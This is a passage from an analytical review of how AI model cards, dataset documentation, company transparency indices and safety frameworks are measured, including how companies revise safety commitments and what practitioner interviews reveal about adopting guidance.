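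The scores also depend on the scorers' decision to ignore linked papers unless the card made clear what information the papers contained. Forty-five of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarizing its key points. A scorer who read those papers would have answered yes more often, but a user in a hurry may not read them.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, started from ethics guidelines instead of the model card template. They compiled 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. The earlier studies had praised five of these cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The five praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the trending ones covered 11. All ten described the quality of the model's training or evaluation.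 None explained how users could understand the reasons for a prediction, or how people could override one.

These totals make the cards look worse than they are, because the original model card template covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. A developer who followed it fully could still miss more than half of the list. The totals therefore combine two gaps, one between the guidelines and the template and another between the template and the cards. Ten cards are also too few to estimate how common any omission is, especially since half of them were chosen because other researchers had praised them.

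### Dataset cards and datasheets

Datasets had the same problem before Hugging Face introduced its dataset card template. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), which describes how the template came about, notes that good documentation practices had not spread widely even among the most popular datasets.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, surveyed all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of March 16, 2023. Of these, 14,011 (58.2%) had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, which leaves 7,433 datasets (30.9%) with text in their cards. Eight months earlier, when there were 6,758 datasets, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found that 28.5% had a card with text. The share rose only slightly because the number of datasets grew nearly as fast as the number of cards with text, which almost quadrupled.

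As with models, people mostly download datasets that have cards, which made up 30.9% of datasets but 95.0% of downloads. The most downloaded datasets also had more complete cards. The template has five main sections, and 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in all five, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

Yang and colleagues detected sections by searching for the exact wording of the template's headings, so they would miss the same topics covered under other headings. They also counted the words in each section. In the top 100 cards, the description of the dataset took up 36.2% of the text and its structure 33.6%, while the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, bias and other limitations, took up 2.1%. Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that only about 2% of *cards* contain this section,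 which can't be right if 86% of the top 100, and 7.9% of the cards with no downloads, have text in all five sections.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 321 dataset cards from July 2022. All of the template's main headings appeared in the cards, but often with nothing below them, so counting headings would have made the cards look almost complete. The considerations section had content in only 9% of the cards, and the section on how the dataset was made in 17%. Licensing information appeared in 41% of the cards, and information about the people who labeled the data in 12%.

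Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, come closest to testing datasets against the original datasheet. They took most of their yes-or-no questions from the datasheet proposal and applied them to 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They left questions that did not apply to a dataset out of its average, which avoids the default points that distorted the White House scores. The study dates from 2023 or earlier, when Hugging Face was much smaller.

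Very few of the datasets had more than half of the information. Developers wrote much more about the data's uses than about how it was made. The documentation covered past uses for 95% of the datasets, recommended uses for 62%, and uses to avoid for only two of the 100. One dataset had information about an ethical review, and none had an analysis of the possible effects on the people in the data. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had information about consent.

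Some differences had more to do with the websites than with the developers. All OpenML and UC Irvine datasets had license information, compared with 68% on Kaggle and 48% on Hugging Face. All OpenML datasets had information about missing values, and none of the Hugging Face ones did. Rondina and colleagues suggest that developers usually supply information when a website has a field for it. If so, changing an upload form may affect more datasets than years of published advice, and a researcher who compares developers on different websites may only be measuring differences between the forms.

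Scientists also document datasets in data papers, journal articles that describe a dataset. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, assessed 4,041 data papers for the information that machine learning developers need, and compared them with dataset papers from a leading machine learning conference. Studies like this can find documentation that a search of Hugging Face would miss. But data papers are peer reviewed, so their completeness is weak evidence of what developers do when nobody reviews their documentation.

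### Scoring with generators and language models

The largest recent study is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026). An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, license and related software. The researchers ran a program on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The program reads each model's repository, generates a bill of materials and scores it out of 100.

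The average score was 54.3 out of 100, which overstates how much information the typical model provides. Every model gets 20 points for fields that the generator fills in, such as the format and serial number of the bill of materials itself. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. The average model got about six of the 30 points for model card information.

The results for single fields are more informative, but a missing field can mean either that the card lacks the information or that the generator failed to extract it. The generator found technical limitations for 16.7% of models, an assessment of safety risks for 9.8% and the names of datasets for 39.4%. It found no intended uses or ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models. People who read cards by hand regularly find intended uses in them, so these zeros almost certainly mean that the generator did not extract the information. Erfan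 and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may have affected which fields appear. They checked 100 bills by hand, but only to confirm that they had recorded the generator's scores correctly. Comparing the bills with the original cards would have shown what the generator missed.

A field can contain text without being informative. The description field contained text for 99.99% of models, but the text was meaningful for only 211 of them (0.22%). The rest had placeholders, which may also reflect the generator more than the developers' cards.

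Limitations were documented for 17.4% of cards in 2022 and 16.7% of models in 2026, but these figures do not show whether documentation of limitations changed, because the two studies used different methods and samples. Liang and colleagues searched every card for keywords, whereas Erfan and colleagues used a different program and included only models with more than 100 downloads, whether or not they had a card. Measuring the change would require applying one validated method to both sets of repositories.

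Language models can recognize a topic even when the text lacks particular keywords. In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues used them to score the documentation of 50 models for less than three dollars in total. For each topic, their system searched the web with Perplexity and gave the results to three language models. Each one classed the topic as covered in detail, mentioned or absent, and the system used the majority label. Companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

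A majority vote helps only if the three models make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and they choose between two answers, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

But all three models read the same search results. If the search misses a safety report, they will all wrongly class the topic as absent, and the vote won't catch the error. Language models may also share a tendency to mistake confident, fluent text for detailed evidence. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scores, so the size of these errors is unknown. They also describe the scoring scheme inconsistently, with 23 topics in the text but 36 in the published list.

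The list of the biggest gaps depends partly on how much each topic is worth. The 50 models lost 148 points on the topic of deceptive behavior, more than on any other. That topic is worth four points per model, so they could have lost up to 200, while red-teaming results are worth one point per model, so they could have lost at most 50. The share of available points lost, which is 74% for deceptive behavior, allows a fairer comparison.

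*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) has a better design for validation. The researchers described a set of data papers by hand before having two language models extract the same information, so the models' answers couldn't influence the human ones. Researchers have to repeat the check whenever they change the language model, the instructions or the kind of document, since a model that works well on journal articles may do worse on a short README file.

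### Specificity, accuracy and usefulness

A few studies have measured more than whether information is present. Mamirov and colleagues measured specificity to some extent by separating detailed from superficial information. In their separate analysis of 100 Hugging Face cards, about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, but often only in general terms. Yang and colleagues had five people rate 150 dataset cards on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.92 for the description of the dataset, 1.21 for the explanation of how the developers had processed the data, and 1.14 for guidance on using it. These ratings are the raters' impressions of quality, and longer cards tended to seem more comprehensive to them.

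Bhat and colleagues give two contrasting examples. The card for PeopleNet, an Nvidia model that detects people and bags in images, says it may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than 20% hidden, and photos taken in the dark. The ethics section of another company's card says the developers tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but doesn't specify which data or whether they checked the result. A scorer checking only for presence would mark both cards yes. With an indicator that required at least one condition under which the model fails, with a number or a named test, scorers could distinguish the two cards. They would also have less to disagree about than with a general question about quality.

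Yes-or-no questions can also be too crude to capture the facts. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that people labeled with help from a language model, a detail that a checklist may be unable to record. It proposes more detailed scales that language models could apply, but these would again require the kind of judgment that Bhat and colleagues' scorers could not agree on.

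None of the surveys of model cards measured accuracy. Doing so would require comparing the cards with other evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the reported evaluations. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) partly did this for 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models, tracing their licenses and sources with the help of legal and AI experts. This takes much longer than checking whether a license field is empty, but it can reveal that the listed license is wrong. Licenses are among the easier facts to check, because there is usually an original document to compare them with. Outsiders often have no such record of how a developer chose its training data or dealt with an ethical problem.

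Researchers have mostly used the popularity of a model or dataset to measure how useful its card is. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. Good cards may attract users, but developers may also put more work into the cards of models that people already use, and large organizations may have more resources both to attract users and to write cards. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from its card. When they deleted the section on how to use the dataset, predicted downloads fell by 1.85%, but this was a change in the model's prediction, not in users' behavior. Liang and colleagues tested the effect on actual downloads by adding cards to 42 models.

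Even a clear effect on downloads would be an odd measure of how useful safety guidance is, because a useful card may reduce downloads. For example, an accurate warning that a model works badly for children should lead some schools to choose another one. A more direct test would be to give people a task, such as choosing a model for a school, and compare the choices of people who had read the full card with those of people who had not.

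## Tracking companies' disclosures from year to year

A single score shows how much a company discloses at one moment. Scoring the company again later shows whether it discloses more than before, which comes closer to measuring whether guidance has changed anything. A second score can also reveal that a company has stopped publishing something.

A difference between two scores shows a change in the company only if the indicators, the companies in the average, the rules about evidence and the scorers' standards all stayed the same. Researchers seldom keep all of these constant, because AI develops so quickly that some questions from 2023 no longer matter, and companies enter the industry, leave it or stop cooperating. Anyone reading a trend therefore needs to know how much of it comes from changes in the method.

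### Three editions of the transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has one of the longest records of companies' disclosures. It scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
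|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Agreement between scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked each company for a report that addressed every indicator, and companies could earn points by publishing information there for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These new disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points.

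The indicators were the same in both years, so this is good evidence that companies disclosed more. The new disclosures ranged from substantial ones, such as the amount of computing power used in training, to modest ones, such as a statement that the company had not used human labor to create training data. The 21-point rise in the average also reflects a change in which companies were scored, and probably some older information that the researchers missed in 2023.

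The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret because the indicators, the companies and the way of collecting evidence all changed at once. The effect of changing which companies were included is the easiest to separate from the others. The averages for the nine companies below are calculated from the scores and changes in the paper.

| Companies in the average | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
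| All 14 | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine scored in both years | 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 | 2025 | 41 |

Only about six points of the 17-point fall come from companies that were in both editions. The other 11 come from the departure of five companies, which had scored above average as a group, and the arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

Part of the remaining six points may come from how the researchers got their evidence. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when the researchers had to compile the evidence instead. That year, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25, partly because a company can publish new facts in its report, while researchers can only find what is already public. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive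 to begin with.

Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by only one or two points, although five of the seven scored lower. Gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer almost offset losses of 29 points at Meta, 14 at OpenAI and smaller losses at the other three.

The change in reporting is more than a matter of method, because companies that stop answering questions have become less transparent in at least one respect. The researchers got reports from 14 of the 19 companies they asked in 2024, but from only seven of the 23 they asked in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to enterprises.

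The effect of the new indicators is the hardest to remove. Many are stricter than before. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. Other indicators are more lenient, such as one that gives a point to a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used, if it says so and names the supplier that does. The researchers could estimate the net effect by scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, although reports written to answer the old questions would be at a disadvantage.

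The clearest evidence that companies disclosed less comes from comparing what they wrote on the same subject in both years. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had given the number of chips it used, but in 2025 it gave only their type and total hours of use. Mistral lost its point for openly releasing model weights because its flagship had changed from an open model to a closed one.

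Other publications have often quoted the fall without these qualifications. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 edition in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also treats the fall as a decline in transparency. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper from November, cites the 17-point drop as evidence that companies have not improved. The index paper itself, however, lists the changes in indicators, companies and reporting among the possible causes. In its data, most of the returning companies scored lower and some stopped disclosing specific facts, but two disclosed far more than before. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December, so it is too early to say whether the losses will last.

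### Comparing each model with its predecessor

Another way to measure a trend is to apply one set of indicators to old and new models at the same time. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 indicators from the 2025 index to 41 releases of models whose weights are available to outsiders, and compared releases with their predecessors in the same family. All 24 indicators concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

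The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all comparisons, there were 38 losses and 28 gains on individual indicators. A study that published only total scores would miss many of these changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the same family of open models, both scored 17 out of 24, but OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2 despite losing two indicators, one of them on the mix of languages in the training data.

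A developer could lose a point without withdrawing a document, because Islam and Zaman counted earlier information toward a newer model only if the developer stated that it still applied. They also scored the documents available in 2026, not those available when each model came out, which may favor older models whose developers had years to add documentation. A language model proposed the scores and both authors checked them, but they did not score independently, so there is no measure of how often they agreed.

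### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment instead of adding up points. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on the risks of advanced AI. The index's Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Institute staff gathered evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

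Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A+ to F, each covering the domains closest to their expertise. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

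The indicators are more stable than those of the transparency index, since 35 of the 37 come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, could lower a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed. The panel also gained a reviewer, and the returning reviewers don't have to weight the evidence as they did before. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed or check whether the returning ones became stricter.

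Letter grades can also make a small change look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score is 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, raising one of the 42 grades by one step would add about 0.007 to the overall score, so three or four such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+. xAI's fall from a D to an F is harder to explain by a few changed grades, because it implies a drop of at least 0.35. But xAI answered the survey for the previous edition and not for this one, so the reviewers had less evidence about it.

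Fixed indicators let other researchers repeat the scoring and trace each lost point to a missing disclosure, but a trivial disclosure can earn as much as an important one. Experts can recognize a serious flaw in a long safety framework, as when the reviewers criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group. But when a grade changes, it is much harder to tell whether the company or the panel has changed. The institute could check by having reviewers regrade some of the previous edition's evidence alongside the new evidence, and by publishing the individual grades without the reviewers' names.

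The Future of Life Institute's priorities also influence what earns credit in its index. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several prominent reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. An advocacy group can still assess companies accurately, and the institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw.

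### When a company rewrites its own standard

The indices so far measure companies against questions that other people wrote, but a company can rewrite its own safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required a pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that version 3.0, from 2026, removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. That version also separated what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

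OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their frameworks depend partly on what competitors do. Under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Under Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose when deciding whether to release it. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

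The main reason for such clauses is competition. A careful developer that stops while others continue may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, is unconvinced. In his comment on the institute's web page, he says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

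When a company revises its safety policy, a scorer has to choose which version to judge the company against. Suppose a company promises to stop training if a model reaches some dangerous capability. It deletes the promise in March, reaches the capability in June and keeps training. The company has complied with its current policy but broken the most important promise in the original.

Comparing a company's conduct with the framework in force at the time shows whether the company follows its own rules, while comparing it with the original framework shows whether its early promises still restrain it. A study can report both results with the dates of the conduct and any rule changes, which also shows whether the company changed a rule shortly before it would have broken it. The original is not always the better standard, because an early framework may require tests that newer models have made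 useless, and replacing them would be an improvement.

To find out how common weakening is, Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share falls to just under half if the 173 commitments that developers added also count as changes. Neither figure measures the overall effect on safety, because deleting a pledge to pause counts the same as making a minor duty less specific.

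Readers could not rely on developers to point out these changes. For the eight revisions that came with a developer's own account, such as a changelog or an announcement, Zhu compared the account with the revision. Developers did not describe 64% of the significant changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, they did not mention even the general kind of commitment involved. They were unclear about 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

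One of the clearest examples is Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its framework had set the threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic explained at length why it had removed its pause commitments, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

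The direction of the changes is more certain than the share of changes that developers left unclear. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases, and language models did the rest of the coding, so no second person scored the changes independently. The models usually agreed on what had changed but agreed less often on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part.

Anyone scoring frameworks should keep copies, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a different text at the same address or under the same version label. Scorers should also state exactly which version each score applies to and repeat their work after each revision.

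### Measuring frameworks against an outside standard

A standard that the company can't edit avoids part of this problem. The Seoul commitments, which 20 companies eventually signed, are the obvious choice. Zhu counts 12 developers that have published the promised framework. The Future of Life Institute found none from Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

Publishing a framework satisfies only the simplest part of the Seoul commitments. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A scorer can therefore check whether a company's framework still contains that promise, even if the company has deleted it from its own policy. But the Seoul text lets companies set their own thresholds, so a company could comply by raising one. A scorer has to track the thresholds as well.

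Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks against criteria that ask for much more than the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low grade does not show that a company broke its promise. They recorded how two companies' frameworks changed during the study. As Zhu notes, they warned that outsiders can't tell without changelogs whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is more specific about revisions. Companies can sign it as one way of meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act, so it is only partly voluntary. Signatories have to maintain a safety framework, assess it at least once a year, and provide a changelog that explains how and why they changed it. Zhu argues that the changelog requirement still allows vague summaries, and proposes that developers list every significant change and its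 direction.

There is little evidence yet that the Code has made companies more open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, signatories scored 11.2 points higher than other companies on average, but the researchers do not credit the Code with this because it came out halfway through their study. More open companies may simply have been more willing to sign. The researchers do think the Code influenced what companies write about. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, and the Code lists this among the risks developers should address. This suggests that the Code influenced the text, but it doesn't show that the company began testing for manipulation because of the Code.

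### How being scored changes disclosure

The 2024 transparency reports are the strongest evidence that an index can change companies' behavior. Companies produced these reports only because the researchers asked for them, and disclosed new facts in them. Some companies might have published the same facts elsewhere later, but they are unlikely to have done so on so many indicators within a few months.

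Wang and colleagues found little public evidence of model weight security at the end of 2024. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, eight of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing how they prevent model theft. The index's researchers say that it led some of these companies to make new disclosures. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the difference between their results does not measure the index's effect.

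Companies can also raise their scores by talking to the researchers who score them. After the researchers sent out draft scores in 2025, the average rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. These gains came from new disclosures, corrections and clarifications, and in a few cases from the researchers scoring more consistently. A company with staff available to answer emails will therefore look more open than an equally open company without such staff.

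Companies sometimes stop disclosing information they used to report. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. In 2025, it reported none of these for its new model, although it still had one of the highest scores. This is one reason to measure an index's effect over several editions, not just in the year after companies first take part.

Companies also learn how to write answers that satisfy the scorers. In 2025, the researchers gave companies examples of satisfactory answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the examples' format. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Copying the format is legitimate, since it makes companies' answers easier to compare, and IBM also disclosed information on six indicators where no other company did, including an estimate that its model had cost $10 million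 to build. But part of the gap between IBM and its competitors may reflect how carefully it filled out the form.

Publishers sometimes encourage companies to work on their scores. The Future of Life Institute's web page lists ways each company can improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the recommendations, such as building a substantial safety team, would require real changes, but a company could satisfy others, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, without changing how it operates. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and pointed out that more than half of them now take part. Their participation suggests that they care about the grade, but it is not evidence that they have made their models safer.

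Researchers could check whether companies are tailoring their disclosures to the published questions by keeping other questions secret until scoring is over. If companies improve on the published questions but not on secret ones about the same subjects, they are probably responding to the questions rather than becoming more open in general. Researchers could use each secret question only once, so every edition would need new ones, along with enough of the old published questions to compare scores across years.

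## Asking practitioners what they do with guidance

The people who work on a company's disclosures usually know how the company produced them, which a disclosure score cannot show. For example, they know whether an engineer wrote a model card while testing the model or a communications team put it together a week after the release. They also know whether writing the card led anyone to change the model, whether anyone could have stopped the release, and why the team left some sections blank.

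Published documents sometimes describe the formal side of these decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, the CEO or someone the CEO designates decides whether to deploy a model after hearing from the company's Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75% for this decision protocol and 0% for a management-level risk committee, which they did not find mentioned. An interviewer could ask how often the advisory group has opposed a release and how the CEO or designee responded.

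Researchers have interviewed practitioners more than they have observed them or run experiments. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Most of the early studies dealt with fairness or documentation, so they are better evidence about why companies neglect guidance in general than about how companies handle catastrophic risks.

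### Why teams ignore guidance or follow it late

In 2018, many teams had no guidance to follow. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the problems were. Interviewees often said that their teams learned of serious fairness problems from customer complaints or the press. One said that developers had a kind of checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. In the survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritize fairness at all, and 21% said their team prioritized it "a lot" or "a great deal".

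Documentation templates were available by 2022, but teams often filled them in after the work was done. *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) reports interviews with 24 practitioners at large technology companies, AI platform companies and consulting firms. All of them already worked on documentation, yet some described it as an afterthought. Companies that documented older models had trouble finding anyone who remembered the details, because the people who built the models had changed teams or left. Documentation written this late cannot have influenced the work it describes, although it may help with the next version. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that prompts data scientists to document a model while they develop it, and tried it with 16 people.

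Employers rarely rewarded the work. Some engineers told Chang and Custis that they would rather spend the time on technical projects, because documentation did not count toward promotion. The chief technology officer of a startup said he could not justify to his board hiring a risk manager when the same money would pay for another data scientist. Rakova, Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of them struggled to fit it into their performance reviews.

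*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* interviewed 25 people in 2022, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Even in official roles, these staff usually could not require changes before a launch. They had to persuade product managers, who controlled the schedule and were under pressure to meet launch dates. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection would mean a delay. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships the staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

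In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 companies, first in interviews and then in workshops where participants helped design a fairness checklist. Participants described fairness efforts as improvised and driven by committed colleagues, who risked their reputations and careers by slowing a project down. One participant self-identified as "this annoying squeaky wheel". This matters for measurement because practice can differ a great deal between teams at the same company, so an interview with one committed employee may suggest that the company uses a template widely when only one team does.

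Templates also fit some tasks badly. Nine of Chang and Custis's 24 participants used public templates, which they adapted to their own needs. One shortened a template because it had too many questions, some of them hard to answer. Several had particular trouble with questions about how others might use or misuse a model. Surveys of model cards find that developers often leave out unsuitable uses and ethical risks. These interviews suggest that some developers do so because they don't know what to write, though others may be hiding what they know.

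Practitioners may also not understand why documentation questions are being asked. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues had 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer questions from the datasheet proposal. The participants did not connect the questions with the ethical problems the datasheet was meant to reveal. A policy manager in Chang and Custis's study said that teams struggled to see why the questions in a model card were relevant to their work.

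A better template would help with some of these problems, but it would not give anyone more time or authority. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers began studying a technology organization expecting to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on its meetings, they concluded that practitioners' resistance to using such tools was the more pressing problem. The study covered only one organization, but that organization already wanted responsible AI processes throughout the company, so a lack of official support does not fully explain the resistance.

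### Where guidance helped

Guidance can give staff grounds to raise a concern. Participants in the checklist workshops thought that if a formal process required awkward questions, people could ask them with less risk of seeming obstructive. One recalled that when a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, "that was magic", because someone with authority had said it. But the participants were mostly predicting how a checklist would work, and they were helping to design it. They also worried that teams would complete it superficially or, if it set numerical targets, find ways to meet them without making anything fairer.

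Chang and Custis collected examples from companies that had already changed their procedures. Some required documentation before a launch review, and others made it a project deliverable or assigned it as a task in the team's ordinary planning system. One engineer said that finishing the assigned task was its own reward. In cases like these, people answer the questions because the company requires it, even if the questions come from a public template.

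Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which advises teams that design AI products, provides a stronger example. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which practitioners said the guidebook alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. This is close to evidence of behavioral change, since the practitioners named both the guidance and something they would have missed. To show that behavior changed, an interviewer would also need to ask what the team did about those risks.

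Teams may also adopt guidance for reasons that have little to do with safety. Chang and Custis's participants said that documentation helped new colleagues learn about a project, made errors easier to trace and reassured customers. These benefits can keep a template in use after a team's enthusiasm for ethics fades, but they may also lead the team to write at length about how to run a model and very little about whom it could harm.

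### What changed after 2022

Practitioners now report more formal work on responsible AI than they did in the first interview studies. Deng and colleagues found that early participants had often never used fairness tools or thought about fairness as part of their jobs. In studies from 2023 onward, more participants described dedicated roles, regular testing and documentation that counted toward their performance targets. Teams had also begun to adapt checklists to their own work, which Madaio, Chen and colleagues examined in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI less priority than other development work, and practitioners still worried that it would turn into box-ticking.

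Some of the apparent progress may come from changes in who took part. Researchers can easily find and interview people in newly created responsible AI jobs, so later samples could look more professional even if most engineers worked as before. Vaast (2025), cited by Deng and colleagues, avoids this problem by returning in 2023 to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. The practitioners perceived a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. This is good evidence of greater awareness, but ChatGPT came out and the European Union negotiated its AI Act during those three years, so the shift can't be credited to any particular guidance.

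The effect of voluntary guidance is especially hard to separate from the effect of expected regulation. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite existing or expected laws to persuade managers to fund their work. A team that adopts a voluntary framework to prepare for a law might have made the same changes with a different framework, or without one.

There is still little interview evidence about the NIST framework. Deng and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which practitioners built frameworks like NIST's into their organizations' processes. These studies show that some practitioners use such frameworks, but not how many do or what they would have done without them. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) examines why organizations that know the NIST framework may fail to adopt it meaningfully. However, it used language models to play the roles of people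 in an organization, so its results can help researchers decide what to ask real users but are not evidence of what those users do.

Even less is known about safety staff at the companies that build the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues recommend studying OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and note that most research up to August 2025 dealt with older kinds of machine learning. The earlier findings may not apply to these companies, because a company with a few major releases a year and a large safety team could handle guidance very differently from one with hundreds of small models. Interviews have therefore provided little evidence so far on whether the White House or Seoul commitments changed how these companies test their models.

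### Surveys of organizations

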